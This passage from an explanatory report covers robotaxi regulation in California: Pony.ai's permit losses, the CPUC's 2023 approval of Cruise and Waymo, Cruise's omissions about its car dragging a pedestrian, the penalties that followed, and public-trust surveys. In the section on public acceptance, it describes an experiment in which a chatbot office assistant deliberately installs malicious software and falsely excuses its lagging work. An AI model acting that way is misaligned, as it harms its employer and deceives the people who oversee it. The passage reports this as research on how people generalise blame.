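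Pony.ai corrected the code that evening and updated every affected car the next day. The DMV suspended the driverless permit anyway, on November 19. Claims Journal's *California Halts Pony.ai's Driverless Testing Permit After Accident* (2021) noted that crashes in driverless testing were not uncommon and that it was unclear what had prompted this suspension. One plausible reason is that a safety driver can take over when the system switches itself off, but a driverless car is left with nobody driving. In March 2022, after NHTSA told Pony.ai that it believed the system had a safety defect, the company filed a recall for three units it had repaired four months earlier.

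Pony.ai could still test with safety drivers until May 2022, when it applied to renew its permit to do so. While reviewing the application, the DMV found numerous violations on the safety drivers' driving records and revoked the permit because Pony.ai had failed to monitor them, UPI (2022) reported. This left the company with no permit to test in California. The Robot Report said three of its 71 drivers were at issue. Pony.ai replied that its tests had caused no reported injuries in 6.8 million miles since 2017, according to TechNode's *California revokes Pony.ai permit in blow to company's self-driving aspirations* (2022).

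Pony.ai received a suspension for the crash and a revocation for poor record-keeping. The rules explain why the record-keeping failure drew the harsher penalty, even though a crash seems more dangerous. California required safety drivers to have clean driving records, and the DMV could check compliance by looking them up, without estimating how safe the software was. The requirement also had a serious purpose, since Uber's only safeguard in Tempe had been a safety driver who was watching television.

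The DMV seems to have rarely refused testing permits. In *Rejected autonomous vehicle test permit applications*, Welsh (2022) asked the DMV for every testing application it had rejected, and the department sent one document, apparently Pony.ai's. That doesn't count companies that withdrew or never applied because they expected to fail. Still, a company's conduct seems to have mattered more for keeping a testing permit than for getting one.

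### San Francisco's case against expansion

In December 2022 both companies asked the CPUC for permission to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. The city's transportation agencies and its disability office protested both requests. They had collected reports of 92 incidents between May 29 and December 31, 2022, in which people called 911 because a driverless car had stopped unexpectedly. The "large majority" involved Cruise, according to the CPUC's *Resolution TL-19145* (2023). Many of the stops were on busy downtown streets and transit routes, and some Cruise cars had blocked buses and light rail vehicles.

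The fire department also complained about driverless cars, which had obstructed a fire vehicle on its way to an emergency, run over a hose and driven into emergency scenes. By August 7, 2023, three days before the commission voted, the city had recorded more than 50 occasions on which driverless cars had impeded first responders.

San Francisco asked the commission to restrict the paid services rather than ban them permanently. It wanted them kept out of downtown and off the streets at peak hours, and it wanted the fleets to grow in fixed steps. It also asked for new measures of whether a company was ready to expand, and 30 days for the public to examine the data. The companies had claimed confidentiality for much of what they reported, so the public saw only redacted versions. The companies also did not have to report unplanned stops.

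The city called Cruise's expansion unreasonable in light of the company's performance. The CPUC's *Resolution TL-19144* (2023) records that the city acknowledged most of the incidents had not involved Waymo's cars. But without mileage data, the city could not tell whether Waymo's cars behaved better or had just driven less.

Los Angeles and the state's transit association also raised concerns. Cruise had 39 letters of support and Waymo had 38, many from business groups and organizations for people with disabilities. Blind people's organizations had a particularly direct interest, since a robotaxi lets a blind person travel alone by car. Mothers Against Drunk Driving supported Waymo.

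Cruise and Waymo both replied that they had met the written requirements and that the city was trying to reopen policy questions the commission had settled in 2020. They said the DMV was responsible for judging whether the cars drove safely, and that cities could use their ordinary powers to enforce traffic law. Cruise added that it had already expanded gradually, starting at night in a limited area. Waymo argued that Cruise's early limits did not justify imposing similar ones on Waymo.

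The traffic enforcement point was weaker than it sounded. A year earlier, San Francisco, Sacramento, Oakland and Los Angeles had told the commission that police could not ticket a car with no driver for a moving violation, such as running a red light. Cruise's reply mentioned only citations for non-moving violations, such as illegal parking.

### What the commission decided it could weigh

On August 10, 2023, the commission approved both requests by 3 votes to 1. It set no limits on hours, area or fleet size beyond those in the DMV permits. It agreed that blocking streets and obstructing firefighters were hazards, but gave three main reasons for approving the expansion anyway.

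The first was legal. The 2020 decision that created the program did not require any level of past performance for approval. Staff had to check that each application was complete and its passenger safety plan was reasonable, and found that both companies passed. But the commission had written that decision itself and could have amended it before voting. San Francisco later argued that the commission should have asked whether its minimum requirements were still adequate once evidence of hazards had accumulated.

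The commission also deferred to the DMV on whether the cars could drive safely. The DMV had approved both companies for the whole city at all hours, and the commission declined to narrow those approvals. Yet the DMV relied on each company's certification that its cars were safe when it issued deployment permits. The city was presenting evidence about how the cars drove to a commission that considered the subject the DMV's job, and the DMV held no public vote at which the city could object.

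Finally, the commission called the city's reported incidents "anecdotes" and said they were not a robust enough set of facts to change its findings. This criticism had some merit, because 911 calls are an uneven sample and the city did not know how many miles the cars had driven. But the evidence was anecdotal partly because the commission had never required companies to report such stops. It had begun work on new reporting requirements only that May.

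San Francisco had also calculated that both companies' cars were in more injury crashes per mile than the average human driver. The commission objected that the city had only six months of data, covering about 790,000 miles for Cruise and 1.9 million for Waymo, and had compared city driving with a national average that includes rural roads. It also looked at the individual crashes. Of Cruise's four, three happened with a safety driver aboard, and three involved another road user running into the back of the Cruise car. Waymo said one of its two involved no contact with its car, and in the other a driver hit a Waymo waiting at a red light.

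The commission was right about the statistics. If crashes happen independently and at a steady rate, four crashes in 790,000 miles are compatible with a true rate of about 1.4 to 13 per million miles, and two in 1.9 million miles with a rate of about 0.1 to 3.8. Because the ranges overlap, these crashes could not reliably show that Waymo was safer than Cruise, let alone how either compared with a human driver on the same streets.

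But the commission was less demanding of the evidence in the companies' favor. It concluded that each had "maintained a good safety record", though a small number of miles cannot establish that either. It also wrote that none of Cruise's reported incidents had caused bodily harm, but the appendix to the same resolution describes a June 2022 crash in which a speeding Toyota Prius hit a driverless Cruise car that had stopped partway through a left turn. People from both cars received treatment for what Cruise called "allegedly minor injuries".

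John Reynolds, one of the commissioners who voted yes, had been a lawyer at Cruise before joining the commission. CPUC (2023) quotes him as saying that the data to compare the cars with human drivers did not exist yet, but that the technology could make roads safer. The commission chose to approve the service and monitor it rather than wait for more evidence, and pointed out that it could modify, suspend or revoke the permits later.

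The vote was discouraging for any company that hoped good conduct would help it win approval. Cruise had caused most of the trouble the city recorded, and Waymo much less, but the commission gave both companies the same permission on the same day, in largely the same words.

### The fire engine collision

A week later, on the night of August 17, a Cruise robotaxi carrying a passenger entered a San Francisco intersection on a green light and collided with a fire engine answering an emergency call. The passenger went to the hospital with minor injuries. Cruise said its car had detected the siren, but that buildings had hidden the engine, which was traveling in the oncoming lane to get around traffic.

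The next day the DMV said it was investigating "recent concerning incidents" and asked Cruise to halve its fleet immediately, to no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 by night. Cruise agreed. The DMV could have suspended Cruise's permit if it judged the cars unsafe for the public, but because Cruise cooperated, the DMV did not have to prove that they were unsafe.

After the collision, regulators had no better statistics than the commission had on August 10. The fire department had been reporting similar incidents for months, though this one injured a passenger. The DMV acted without waiting for a reliable crash rate, and only against Cruise. Waymo, which had received the same approval eight days earlier, kept its whole fleet on the road. Cruise was still under the reduced limits in October, when a much worse crash led the DMV to suspend its driverless permits.

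## What Cruise told regulators after the October 2023 crash, and what it lost

In October 2023, Cruise was still running the reduced fleet it had agreed to in August. At about 9:29 p.m. on October 2, the driver of a Nissan Sentra hit a woman crossing Fifth Street in downtown San Francisco. The impact threw her in front of an empty Cruise robotaxi in the next lane. The robotaxi ran over her, stopped, then pulled forward about 20 feet with her underneath. The Nissan's driver fled.

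Cruise told reporters that its car had stopped immediately, and it did not tell most of the officials it briefed the next day that the car had dragged a pedestrian. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24. Cruise never carried passengers without a driver again, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024.

The most detailed record comes from two reports that Cruise commissioned and filed with the CPUC (Cruise, 2024). The engineering consultancy Exponent reconstructed the crash, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel examined what Cruise told officials and the press.

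### Why the car moved again

The woman had started crossing against a "Do Not Walk" signal, passed through the robotaxi's lane and paused in the next one. The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph without braking, carried her on its hood and roof for 1.7 seconds, and threw her into the robotaxi's path. The robotaxi reached her 0.78 seconds after she landed. Its software ordered braking only a quarter of a second before impact, which cut its speed from 19.1 mph to 18.6.

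Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably also have hit the woman. Cruise's software had tracked her and the Nissan, and the paths it predicted for them were consistent with a collision, but it did not predict that she could end up in the robotaxi's lane.

A human driver would probably not have made the car's next mistake, which Exponent traced through several steps:

1. Just before impact, the car's laser sensors could see only the woman's raised leg, which pointed toward the neighboring lane. The software therefore recorded a collision with the side of the car instead of the front.
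2. Cruise had programmed a milder response to a side collision. The car would pull over in the outermost lane, whereas a frontal collision would have triggered an emergency stop.
3. The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabeled the lane's edge, so the software looked for somewhere else to stop.
4. After standing still for less than a tenth of a second, the car drove on and reached 7.7 mph. A side camera showed the woman's legs throughout, but the software never classified or tracked her under the car.
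5. One rear wheel turned out of step with the others. The software treated this as a fault and stopped the car.

The car stopped without ever recognizing that a person was underneath it. Cruise's cars could travel up to 100 feet, or a full block, while looking for a place to pull over. In Exponent's view, an attentive driver would have known that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

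### What Cruise knew by morning

Cruise's staff reached the scene within about 15 minutes. One contractor saw blood and skin two to three car lengths from where the car had stopped, and the contractor's photographs were in a company database by 2:23 a.m. The car's 45-second recording from nine cameras was ready at 2:14 a.m., but Cruise's system didn't alert anyone until 6:28 a.m., when the rest of the car's data had finished uploading.

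At 3:45 a.m. an engineer, Matt Wood, worked out from remote assistance data that the car had moved with the woman underneath, then posted this in a company chat channel with 77 employees. Managers discussed it at 6:00, and senior leaders, including chief executive Kyle Vogt, did so at 6:45. Quinn Emanuel found that more than 100 employees had heard about the dragging before Cruise first briefed a government official that morning.

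Cruise's senior leaders were preoccupied with press coverage. Early news stories blamed the robotaxi and left out the Nissan, partly because the fire department's statement had mentioned only an autonomous vehicle. Executives described the company as "under siege". Overnight, Cruise began showing reporters a 21-second clip in which the Nissan hit the woman first, but the clip ended before the robotaxi dragged her. Cruise also told reporters that its car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian".

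The communications team drafted that sentence soon after midnight, before it knew about the dragging. At the 6:45 meeting, senior leaders decided not to change the company's public account. An employee wrote in an internal message that the leaders were leaning toward not sharing more "unless we're backed into a corner". Staff kept giving reporters the false sentence into the afternoon, and outlets including CNBC and ABC News repeated it.

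Two days later, a Forbes reporter who had heard about the dragging from Aaron Peskin, president of the city's Board of Supervisors, asked Cruise about it. Cruise chose not to respond. Its head of communications believed the company had "no obligation to share anything with the press". Forbes published the story on October 6, apparently the first public report that the car had dragged her.

### The briefings on October 3

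With regulators, Cruise planned instead to show the full 45-second video, let it "speak for itself", and answer whatever questions followed. According to notes from a meeting to prepare for NHTSA, a deputy general counsel considered the car's second movement the "Biggest issue candidly". The team drafted an answer in case NHTSA asked about the movement, but did not plan to bring it up.

| Time | Officials | What Cruise showed or told them | Did the dragging come up? |
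|---|---|---|---|
| About 10:05 a.m. | Mayor's transportation adviser | Full video, twice, over a poor connection | No |
| 10:30 a.m. | NHTSA | Part of the full video | No |
| 11:30 a.m. | DMV and California Highway Patrol | Disputed | No |
| About 12:30 p.m. | CPUC, by telephone | A spoken summary | No |
| 3:30 p.m. | City transportation, police and fire departments | Full video, up to six times, with no interruptions | Yes, because officials asked |

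At the NHTSA meeting, Wood's home internet connection kept failing. At least two participants recalled that Wood paused the video after the first impact to take questions and never restarted it. An NHTSA official asked whether the car's sensors could tell that a pedestrian was trapped, and Wood answered yes. That was at best incomplete, since Exponent later found that the software had detected the pedestrian's legs only briefly. Either Wood or an official remarked that driving on with a person trapped under the car would be the worst possible response, but nobody from Cruise mentioned that the car had done this.

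A Cruise lawyer told a colleague afterwards that the video had cut out before the car moved again, and expected NHTSA to ask about it after receiving the full video, which Cruise sent at 1:40 p.m. This is good evidence that Cruise did not plan to hide the dragging from the federal government.

The DMV meeting mattered more because the DMV could take away Cruise's permits. The agency's director was at Cruise's offices that day for a meeting about expanding the San Francisco fleet, which had been arranged before the crash. At 8:28 a.m., Cruise's head of government affairs had emailed the director a summary of the crash that left out the dragging.

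The DMV said the video it saw ended when the car first stopped. All but one of the Cruise employees who discussed the question said they had shown the full version, though they also recalled connection problems. The meeting's agenda linked to a 12-second clip that ended before the robotaxi reached the woman, and a forensic search of Wood's computer did not establish which video the officials had seen. Quinn Emanuel thought Cruise had more likely shown the full video, but that the officials had probably missed its ending, perhaps because some looked away in shock.

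Whichever video Cruise showed the DMV, nobody at the company told the agency in words that the car had dragged the pedestrian. Two employees told Quinn Emanuel that a colleague who attended the meeting felt relieved afterwards, and one of them recalled the colleague saying something like "we dodged a bullet".

The CPUC received only a telephone call. Its analyst, Ashlyn Kong, later swore that Cruise's representative had described an immediate stop and had not offered any video. The representative remembered offering the full video and hearing Kong decline. A Cruise document from October 10, before the dispute began, partly supports the representative's account. Another CPUC analyst formally requested the video on October 5 and had received no earlier offer of it, according to the sworn *Declaration of Bezawit Dilgassa* (Dilgassa, 2023). Cruise supplied the video on October 19, the day it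 was due. Its written answer described the car pulling over but still did not mention that a woman was underneath.

Only the afternoon meeting with the city went as Cruise had intended. The video played properly, and a fire official noticed the car stop and start again. After asking to see the video again, officials asked whether the car was moving with the woman under it, and Cruise's staff said yes. Two of the four Cruise employees present had never watched the full video before, and one of them told Quinn Emanuel they had thought "what the hell, why is the car moving again".

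The plan could therefore work only if the connection was good and the audience paid attention. By the afternoon, Cruise knew the connection had failed during its meeting with NHTSA, and its engineers had shown senior leaders a detailed chart of the second movement at 12:40 p.m. But no one at Cruise called the DMV back to make sure it understood. The city departments learned more that day than the agencies that controlled Cruise's permits.

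### Reports that left out the dragging

Federal rules also required Cruise to describe the crash in writing. The reporting form under NHTSA's Standing General Order calls for "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". Cruise left the dragging out of its first report, which it filed at 2:37 p.m. on October 3, about an hour after sending NHTSA the full video.

A paralegal wrote the report and told Quinn Emanuel that nobody had mentioned the dragging to him. He needed approval from two people, including the deputy general counsel who had discussed the second movement that morning. Senior staff revised other details, such as changing "launching" the pedestrian to "deflecting" her, but did not add the second movement.

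For the follow-up report a week later, the paralegal asked colleagues whether there was any news about the incident or the woman's condition. A colleague replied "Unfortunately no", meaning only that he had no medical news. The paralegal reported no updates, and no lawyer appears to have checked. Cruise first described the dragging in a November 3 report, after GM urged it to. By then it had lost its permits.

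Some employees argued that the form covered only the collision. Quinn Emanuel rejected this, and the form's wording is hard to read that way. NHTSA soon had the facts from the video, but officials rely on written reports to sort and compare hundreds of crashes, and a search of those reports for cars that moved after hitting someone would have missed this crash.

### The DMV suspends the permits

The DMV learned of the second movement from another government agency, which it did not name. On October 10 it asked Cruise for complete video. Three days later Cruise showed the DMV a new nine-minute compilation from six cameras that left out the low front views, which showed the impact and the dragging most clearly. DMV officials objected that this was not the video they had seen before and asked for the nine-camera version, which Cruise uploaded that day.

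At a meeting on October 16, officials told Cruise that it had misled them. That evening, Cruise's vice president of government affairs spent half an hour on the phone with a highway patrol official, who said his colleagues felt they had been "punked". After the call, she thought she had repaired the relationship.

The California DMV suspended Cruise's deployment permit on October 24 (*Order of Suspension*, 2023). It found that the cars were "not safe for the public's operation" because they might respond to a pedestrian collision in a way that worsened the injuries, and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information by failing to disclose the second movement on October 3. In its *Order of Suspension* for Cruise's driverless testing permit, the DMV cited the same omission as evidence of an unreasonable risk to the public.

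The suspension had no set end date, and Cruise kept its permit to test with a safety driver, according to the California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023). To apply for reinstatement, Cruise had to explain what caused the crash and why it had not shared complete data at first, and show that it had tested a fix.

It is unclear whether the DMV would have suspended Cruise if the company had been candid. Either ground was enough under the DMV's rules, and the car's behavior was alarming on its own. But the DMV had the full video for 11 days before it acted, which suggests it did not regard the software fault alone as an emergency. After the fire engine collision, it had accepted a smaller fleet. If Cruise had explained the dragging on October 3 and taken its cars off the road, it might have been able to negotiate another restriction.

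On October 3, Cruise's engineers and safety staff asked whether to ground the fleet until they could change the software. Vogt and the chief operating officer decided that the evidence didn't justify it, and Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case", meaning an extremely rare event. By Cruise's own count, its cars had driven more than five million miles without a pedestrian injury before the crash. A month later, Cruise recalled all 950 of its automated driving systems to make the software change.

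By then Cruise had also stopped driverless service everywhere else. California's order did not apply in Arizona or Texas, but Cruise voluntarily paused its robotaxis there two or three days after the suspension, saying it needed to rebuild public trust.

### Did Cruise intend to mislead anyone?

Quinn Emanuel interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors, reviewed more than 205,000 documents, and reported in January 2024. The evidence it found did not establish an intent to mislead regulators. The firm called the suspension a "self-inflicted wound" and blamed poor leadership, bad judgment, weak coordination and an "us versus them" attitude toward officials.

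The firm considered it implausible that Cruise would send NHTSA the full video while trying to hide the same facts from the DMV. It also cited the open discussion with the city departments, but that is weaker evidence than it seems because the employees who argued for showing the city the video had not yet watched it and did not know it showed the dragging. The investigators did not interview any regulators, so their account of the disputed meetings comes from one side's memories and documents.

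In *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, automated driving lawyer Bryant Walker Smith questions the report's scope and independence. He notes that GM was also Quinn Emanuel's client. The report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but has nothing on GM's, and almost nothing on what the two companies said to each other, even though GM's urging led Cruise to correct its report to federal regulators. Some staff were unavailable for interviews after Cruise laid them off. Smith also criticizes the heavy redactions in the work of Exponent, a consultancy known for working with defendants, in which Cruise blacked out even the number of cameras on its car.

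Smith is most critical of what Cruise told the public. He thinks the company at some point began misleading the public intentionally, and that Quinn Emanuel collected compelling evidence of this but softened its conclusion. Messages from the morning of October 3 support him, showing that senior leaders knew the car had moved again, discussed correcting the public account, and decided against it.

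The missing material about GM probably matters less for October 3, because nothing in the record suggests that GM ran the briefings. Most of the damaging evidence about Cruise comes from the report, even though Cruise paid for it. Smith also objects to describing the incident only as a driverless car dragging a pedestrian, because that leaves out the human driver who hit her and fled.

In November 2024 Cruise undercut Quinn Emanuel's conclusion about intent by accepting responsibility for a criminal charge. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, the company was charged with giving NHTSA a false record "with the intent to impede, obstruct, or influence the investigation".

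The two conclusions conflict only in part. When Cruise released the law firm's report, it said the finding on intent covered the oral briefings of October 3, while the criminal charge concerned Cruise's written report to regulators. Cruise admitted the charge, which a company may do to avoid a trial, so no court tested the evidence. Still, ten months after publishing the law firm's finding of no proof of intent, Cruise formally accepted that its false report was intended to influence an investigation.

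### Fines, dismissals and layoffs

| Date | Authority | Payment | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 20, 2024 | CPUC | $112,500 | More reporting of collisions in California |
| September 26, 2024 | NHTSA | $1.5 million | Two years of regular reports and meetings |
| November 14, 2024 | Justice Department | $500,000 | Three-year agreement to defer prosecution, with a safety compliance program |

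The CPUC's *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023) ordered Cruise to show why it should not face penalties for leaving out essential facts, which can break the commission's rules even when nobody means to mislead. The CPUC also objected to a blog post in which Cruise said it had "proactively shared information" with regulators. Liedtke (2023) reported that the company could owe up to $1.5 million, or $100,000 a day for 15 days.

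Cruise offered $75,000 to settle. According to a news report reposted by JNY Law, the judge suggested a higher figure at a hearing in February 2024 and told the company's officials to "Take the hint". They immediately raised the offer to $112,500. Claims Journal (2024) described this as the maximum penalty, at $7,500 a day. That daily limit comes from the section of state law on passenger carriers, while the $100,000 figure came from a section on public utilities. The judge's decision accepting the settlement came on June 20, according to the CPUC's *CPED Monthly Activity Report* (2024).

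NHTSA asked for more money and more information. Its *Consent Order* required Cruise to report every 90 days on its mileage in each zip code, its software updates, its cars' known traffic violations and the measures it used to decide whether to expand. NHTSA could extend the order for a third year. Cruise also reviewed its older crash reports and found four others that needed more detail about what its system had done, so the omission in October was not the only one. Those four crashes happened at low speed and involved no severe injuries.

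Many of the people responsible for the briefings lost their jobs. Vogt resigned in November 2023, and the chief product officer and the head of communications also left. Nine more people left in December, including leaders from the legal, government affairs, operations and safety teams. CBT News reported that Cruise also laid off 900 of its 3,800 employees that month.

The three fines total about $2.1 million. Press reports put Cruise's settlement with the injured woman at between $8 million and $12 million. A rational company would not have feared the fines much, even if it had known about them in advance. The suspension cost Cruise far more, because it still had to pay for its engineers, cars and buildings but could no longer sell driverless rides in its home city or show investors that the service was growing.

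### Why GM stopped funding robotaxis

Cruise tried to resume operations in 2024. It began driving again in Phoenix, Dallas and Houston, first with human drivers and later with its self-driving system supervised by safety drivers. In June, GM agreed to put another $850 million into the company, which EVMagz described as money for resumed testing. In August, Cruise agreed to offer rides through Uber's app from 2025.

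On December 10, 2024, GM announced that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxi work, citing an increasingly competitive market and the time and money needed to expand the business. It said it would merge Cruise's technical staff into its own work on driver assistance. GM had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise since 2016 and expected to save more than $1 billion a year, or about $2.7 million a day, which is more than the three fines combined. In February 2025, Cruise laid off about half of its remaining staff.

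The common view that concealment destroyed Cruise explains the events of late 2023 well. The DMV gave the omission as a reason for suspending both permits, and Cruise then stopped service in other states, lost its chief executive and cut a quarter of its staff. Until then, GM had been publicly committed to Cruise. Autoblog's *California DMV yanks GM Cruise's license to operate without a backup driver* (2023) noted that GM had called Cruise a "giant growth opportunity" and had repeated in June its forecast that the business would generate $50 billion in annual revenue by 2030.

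But concealment does not explain why GM pulled out when it did. If GM had considered Cruise's reputation beyond repair, it would have had little reason to promise $850 million eight months after the crash. When GM pulled out in December 2024, Cruise's legal trouble was ending. It had replaced its leaders and settled with the CPUC, NHTSA and the Justice Department. No regulator had ordered it to close, and Arizona and Texas had never suspended it.

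The other explanation is that GM would have cut Cruise anyway, because its system was weak and its program was expensive. Cruise's cars had blocked streets and obstructed firefighters long before October. The New York Times reported in November 2023 that Cruise employed about 1.5 support workers for every car, and that they stepped in to help every 2.5 to 5 miles. A robotaxi that needs more than one worker has not yet saved the cost of a driver, though such help doesn't mean that a crash was close. Ford and Volkswagen had closed their joint self-driving company, Argo AI, in October 2022 without any scandal, and Ford said that profitable self-driving cars at scale were still a long way off.

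This account does not easily explain the months just before the crash, when Cruise was adding cities and GM was defending the cost. The crash is also weak evidence that the whole system was bad, because it was a rare sequence of events and Cruise changed the software within weeks. A bad system also doesn't explain why so many of the people who left were lawyers, lobbyists and communications staff.

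Most likely, Cruise lost more than a year of driverless service because of how it handled the crash, and GM was unwilling to keep paying while Cruise caught up. Waymo was providing about 150,000 paid rides a week by October 2024, while Cruise was still testing with safety drivers. Uber's program had ended similarly, after a crash delayed a company that was already spending heavily and falling behind. Unlike Uber, whose worst failures came before its crash, Cruise made its most damaging mistakes in the day after.

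If Cruise had been candid with regulators, it might have kept some of its cars on the road and still closed a few years later, as Argo did. Better evidence about that would have to come from GM's own discussions of Cruise, which Smith noticed were missing from the story.

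## How crashes and cover-ups affect public acceptance

Cruise's leaders left a false account of the October 2023 crash uncorrected while they worried about press coverage. A robotaxi company depends on its public image because people must be willing to ride in its cars, and residents who never ride can still press officials to keep the cars out.

### Most Americans would rather not ride

Bishop (2026), in *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car*, reports on a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026. Asked how comfortable they would feel in a driverless car, 71 percent chose one of the two lowest answers, including 43 percent who chose "not at all". Sixteen percent would be somewhat comfortable, and 7 percent extremely or very comfortable.

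A larger survey from February and March 2026 produced similar results. Batur and Pendyala, in *America meets the self-driving car*, analyzed answers from 8,567 adults and found that about 25 percent would feel somewhat or very comfortable riding alone in an autonomous vehicle, and 22 percent would feel that way walking or cycling near one. About 7 percent had ridden in one, slightly more than Pew found. The wording may explain the difference, since some people may think "autonomous vehicle" includes a car with driver assistance.

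In both surveys, people who had ridden were far more comfortable than people who had not.

| Survey | Answer counted | Have ridden | Have not ridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, reported by Bishop | Extremely or very comfortable riding | 40% | 5% |
| Batur and Pendyala | Somewhat or very comfortable riding alone | 72% | 21% |

A ride may make people more comfortable with driverless cars, but riders chose to get in, so many of them were probably comfortable already. They also tend to be younger, richer and better educated, and those groups are more comfortable with the technology anyway. Pew's figures imply that about 70 percent of the adults who would be extremely or very comfortable have never been in a driverless car. Interviewing the same people before and after their first ride would be a better test of whether riding changes their views.

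The motoring organization AAA asks about fear and trust instead of comfort. In its 2025 survey of 888 adults, 13 percent said they would trust a self-driving vehicle, up from 9 percent a year earlier but below the 15 percent of 2022, according to Kelley Blue Book's *Survey*. The margin of error was 4.4 points, so the latest rise could be due to chance. AAA Oregon/Idaho reported that about six in ten would be afraid to ride in a self-driving vehicle, and KQAK reported that 53 percent of drivers told AAA they would not choose to ride in a robotaxi. By October 2026, Broderick (2026) wrote in *More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns* that the public might be warming to the cars.

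### What polls recorded after the crashes

The clearest drop in trust came after Uber's fatal crash in Tempe in March 2018. In late 2017, 63 percent of American drivers told AAA they would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving vehicle. By April 2018 the figure was 73 percent, according to CollisionWeek's *AAA Reports Trust in Autonomous Vehicles Slips* (2018). Fortune (2018) reported that 63 percent of adults in the April survey also said they would feel less safe walking or cycling near a self-driving vehicle.

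AAA surveyed more than 1,000 people that April, so a ten-point change is too large to dismiss as sampling error. But a Tesla using Autopilot had also crashed in California that March, killing its driver, and the survey could not separate the effects of the two crashes. Many respondents may not have known that the Tesla had driver assistance while the Uber had an automated driving system.

An earlier Tesla crash had a smaller effect. In July 2016, the consultancy AlixPartners surveyed more than 1,500 Americans, about two weeks after news broke of a fatal crash that May. Interest in self-driving had fallen about three points since a similar survey six weeks earlier, while awareness of the technology had risen about ten points, according to Insurance Journal's *Effect of Tesla Crash on Public Views of Driverless Cars* (2016). A three-point difference between two surveys of that size could be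 due to chance.

No pollster seems to have published comparable readings from just before and just after the Cruise crash. WardsAuto cited a survey of 2,000 Americans in which 61 percent said they would not trust a self-driving vehicle with their loved ones, but without an earlier reading that figure cannot show a decline. AAA's trust figure fell from 15 percent in 2022 to 9 percent in 2024, but that period includes many months of news about robotaxis blocking streets and fire engines as well as the Cruise crash. The slight recovery in J.D. Power's confidence surveys in 2024 also suggests that the crash did not cause a large and lasting loss of trust.

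The effect of the Tempe crash had at least partly faded by 2025, when fewer people told AAA they were afraid of self-driving cars. But the share who expressed trust also fell, from 20 percent just after the crash to 13 percent, while the share who were unsure grew from 7 percent to about a quarter.

### Does one company's crash hurt its rivals?

Good conduct gives a company an advantage over careless rivals if the public blames only the company responsible for a crash. If the public blames the whole industry, a careful company also loses public support over rivals' crashes that it could not have prevented.

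After the Cruise crash, others in the industry acted as if they expected to share the blame. In Axios' *How self-driving cars can gain the public's trust* (2023), Edwin Olson, chief executive of the rival developer May Mobility, emphasized learning from what had happened over assigning blame. Cathy Chase, president of Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, said companies should be open about their cars' limitations and that she didn't see them doing so.

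Experiments suggest that people generalize from one AI system to others. In *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024) had about 720 Americans read about an office assistant, either a chatbot or a human. The assistant either deliberately downloaded malicious software and used the damage as an excuse for falling behind, or installed ordinary software. People who read about the malicious chatbot thought chatbot assistants in general were more likely to act immorally, and those who read about the malicious human thought the same of human assistants.

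In a second experiment, with 684 participants, the assistant had a name and people judged either AIs in general or humans in general. One AI's misconduct still lowered opinions of AIs, but one human's no longer lowered opinions of humans. Manoli and colleagues suggest that people see AIs as more alike than humans are. They also describe 13 experiments by Longoni and colleagues, with more than 3,000 participants, in which people generalized more from an AI's mistakes in running welfare programs than from a human's.

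These experiments are only indirect evidence about robotaxis. The participants read a short story about an office, answered questions straight away and lost nothing by disapproving. The malicious assistant both caused harm and made a false excuse in the same story, so participants may have been angry about the harm, the dishonesty or both. No published experiment seems to have varied whether a self-driving company told the truth about a crash and then measured trust in its competitors.

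*Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust* compared how people judged identical accidents involving either an autonomous vehicle or a human driver. In five of six scenarios, people blamed the autonomous vehicle more and trusted it less, though in the sixth the pattern sharply reversed. A company may therefore lose trust over a crash that people would excuse in a human driver, which gives it a motive to say as little as possible.

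Car sales are stronger evidence than questionnaires, because buyers are spending their own money. In 2015, regulators revealed that Volkswagen had rigged its diesel cars to pass emissions tests. Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues (2019), in *Firms and Collective Reputation*, found that the scandal also hurt other German carmakers. In an earlier version of the paper, they estimated that BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Smart together lost US sales of about 105,000 vehicles, worth $5.2 billion. Most of the loss came from damage to the shared reputation of German cars. Buyers' move away from diesel added to the loss, while Volkswagen customers who switched to the other German brands reduced it.

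Volkswagen and Cruise both misled regulators. But other German carmakers also sold diesels, so buyers had reason to suspect them of the same cheating, whereas Cruise's omissions gave riders little reason to doubt Waymo's honesty. Riders can also switch robotaxi companies in minutes, so a rival might gain more from new customers than it loses from reduced trust.

A study of safety recalls found that criticism of one car brand spreads to others on social media. The researchers told ScienceBlog that the effect was stronger when the recalled brand dominated the market. If robotaxis follow the same pattern, mistakes by Waymo, the largest American operator, would harm the industry more than those by a small newcomer.

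Still, people distinguish between brands. The website Autolist polled 1,326 consumers in March and April 2018, after the Tesla and Uber crashes, and they still trusted Tesla most for self-driving cars, according to CleanTechnica's *The Most Trusted Company For Self-Driving Tech?* (2018). In research described in The Conversation, Tesla's brand reduced the perceived risk of an autonomous vehicle four times as much as Ford's did. Consumers evidently judged Tesla on more than its crash record.

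In *Navigating autonomous vehicle crashes*, Testa, Ciacci and colleagues collected Cruise's 29 posts on X between October 2023 and June 2024, along with 433 public replies. Some people complained that Cruise had left out details and cut the video, and some said they preferred Waymo or Tesla. Over a third of the replies came on October 24, the day California suspended Cruise's permits, though Cruise also posted more that day than on any other.

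Software classified 59 percent of the replies as positive and 21 percent as negative, a surprisingly favorable result for a company in disgrace. The software matched words against a list of emotional terms, which can easily miss sarcasm. People who reply to a robotaxi company's posts are also probably more interested in robotaxis than the average voter. Testa and colleagues found that the replies were positive in October 2023, when Cruise was mostly blaming the human driver, and turned negative when Cruise resumed posting in 2024 after five months of silence. The study has no comparison group, so it cannot show that Cruise's messages caused either reaction.

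Regulators, at least, treated Cruise and Waymo separately. In March 2024, five months after Cruise's suspension, the CPUC approved an expansion of Waymo's service, according to a press release from the Teamsters (2024), a union that represents drivers.

### Ridership grew while the public stayed wary

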